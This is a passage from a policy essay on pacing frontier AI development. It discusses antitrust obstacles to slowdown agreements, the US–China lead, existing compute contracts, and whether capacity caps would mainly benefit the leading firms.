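An agreement among rivals to build less or release models later could count as an agreement to restrict output, which American law treats about as severely as price-fixing. A safety motive would not automatically make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that it had to forbid competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe work. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

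*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until the US government takes the lead.

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private deal but a much smaller one to regulation. If Congress capped research compute, companies would be obeying a law rather than making a pact. The Defense Production Act also gives companies some protection from antitrust claims when they join government-sponsored voluntary agreements. But its usual purpose is to expand supply, and nobody has tested whether it could cover an agreement to slow down.

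Companies might also slow down without any agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each can slow down because it expects its rival to do the same, and American law generally allows companies to make similar decisions independently. Such restraint would be fragile among half a dozen developers with unreleased models, and executives who discussed it privately could turn it into an illegal agreement.

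### Chinese developers

American developers and policymakers fear that slowing down would let China take the lead. Anthropic argues in *2028* that a close race would itself be dangerous, because companies would release models with fewer precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate. The paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts but thinks they will go best while the United States is far ahead.

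Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind American developers and both work at the same full speed. If the Americans slow down until the Chinese catch up, they delay their own progress by six months, the length of their lead, however much they slow. At half speed, the lead lasts 12 months, and the Americans make six months' worth of progress in that time. At a quarter of full speed, it lasts eight months, and they make two months' worth.

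Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety work would greatly reduce the danger. The American lead is now several months, but Anthropic thinks tighter export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. His plan for slowing down therefore depends on either those controls or an agreement with China. American developers might be able to slow down for a little longer than their present lead, since followers would have fewer new American models to copy.

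Its lead in compute gives the United States some room to slow down. If tighter controls gave it 11 times as much compute as China, and American capacity then stopped growing while China's tripled every year, China would need about 26 months to catch up. If the freeze continued indefinitely, the United States would still lose its lead.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not automatically bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances, among other things. This argument makes it easier to accept losing a little of the US lead. It does less to address the worry that Chinese developers would build dangerous systems themselves. Only an agreement that covers China could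 address that risk.

### Chips that developers have already promised to pay for

Long contracts make a slowdown expensive, because developers have to pay for much of their compute even if they leave it idle. Many investors would probably oppose a limit, since roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

Under a limit on research, developers could still use their chips to serve customers or do safety work. If a rule had moved half of Anthropic's research compute spending to serving customers in the first half of 2026, its spending on serving them would have tripled. Anthropic was short of capacity that spring, so it could probably have sold much of the extra. But if every developer did the same, prices would fall, and customers might pay less for older models.

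A cap on total capacity would be much harder to reconcile with the contracts. The government could exempt capacity that companies had already ordered, but the cap might then not affect Anthropic's growth for years, because its recent deals alone cover about ten times the capacity it had at the end of 2025. Without the exemption, developers, cloud companies and lenders would have to divide large losses, probably in court. Each new contract signed before a cap would increase either the exempt capacity or those losses.

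### Who would gain from a limit?

Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. This concern makes economic sense. In the earlier invented example of five rivals, capping their spending at what a single owner would spend would raise their combined profit from $144 billion to $400 billion, even if the cap did nothing for safety. Customers would get less AI and pay more for it.

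Developers' own interest in a limit is a good reason to have someone else design the rules. That interest doesn't show that the danger is false, and a few companies already dominate the industry without a limit. A freeze at today's capacities would lock in Google's advantage and keep newcomers small. An equal cap on every company's research compute would instead bind the largest developers first and leave smaller ones room to catch up. The leaders' response to an equal cap would be a better test of their motives than their support for pacing in general.
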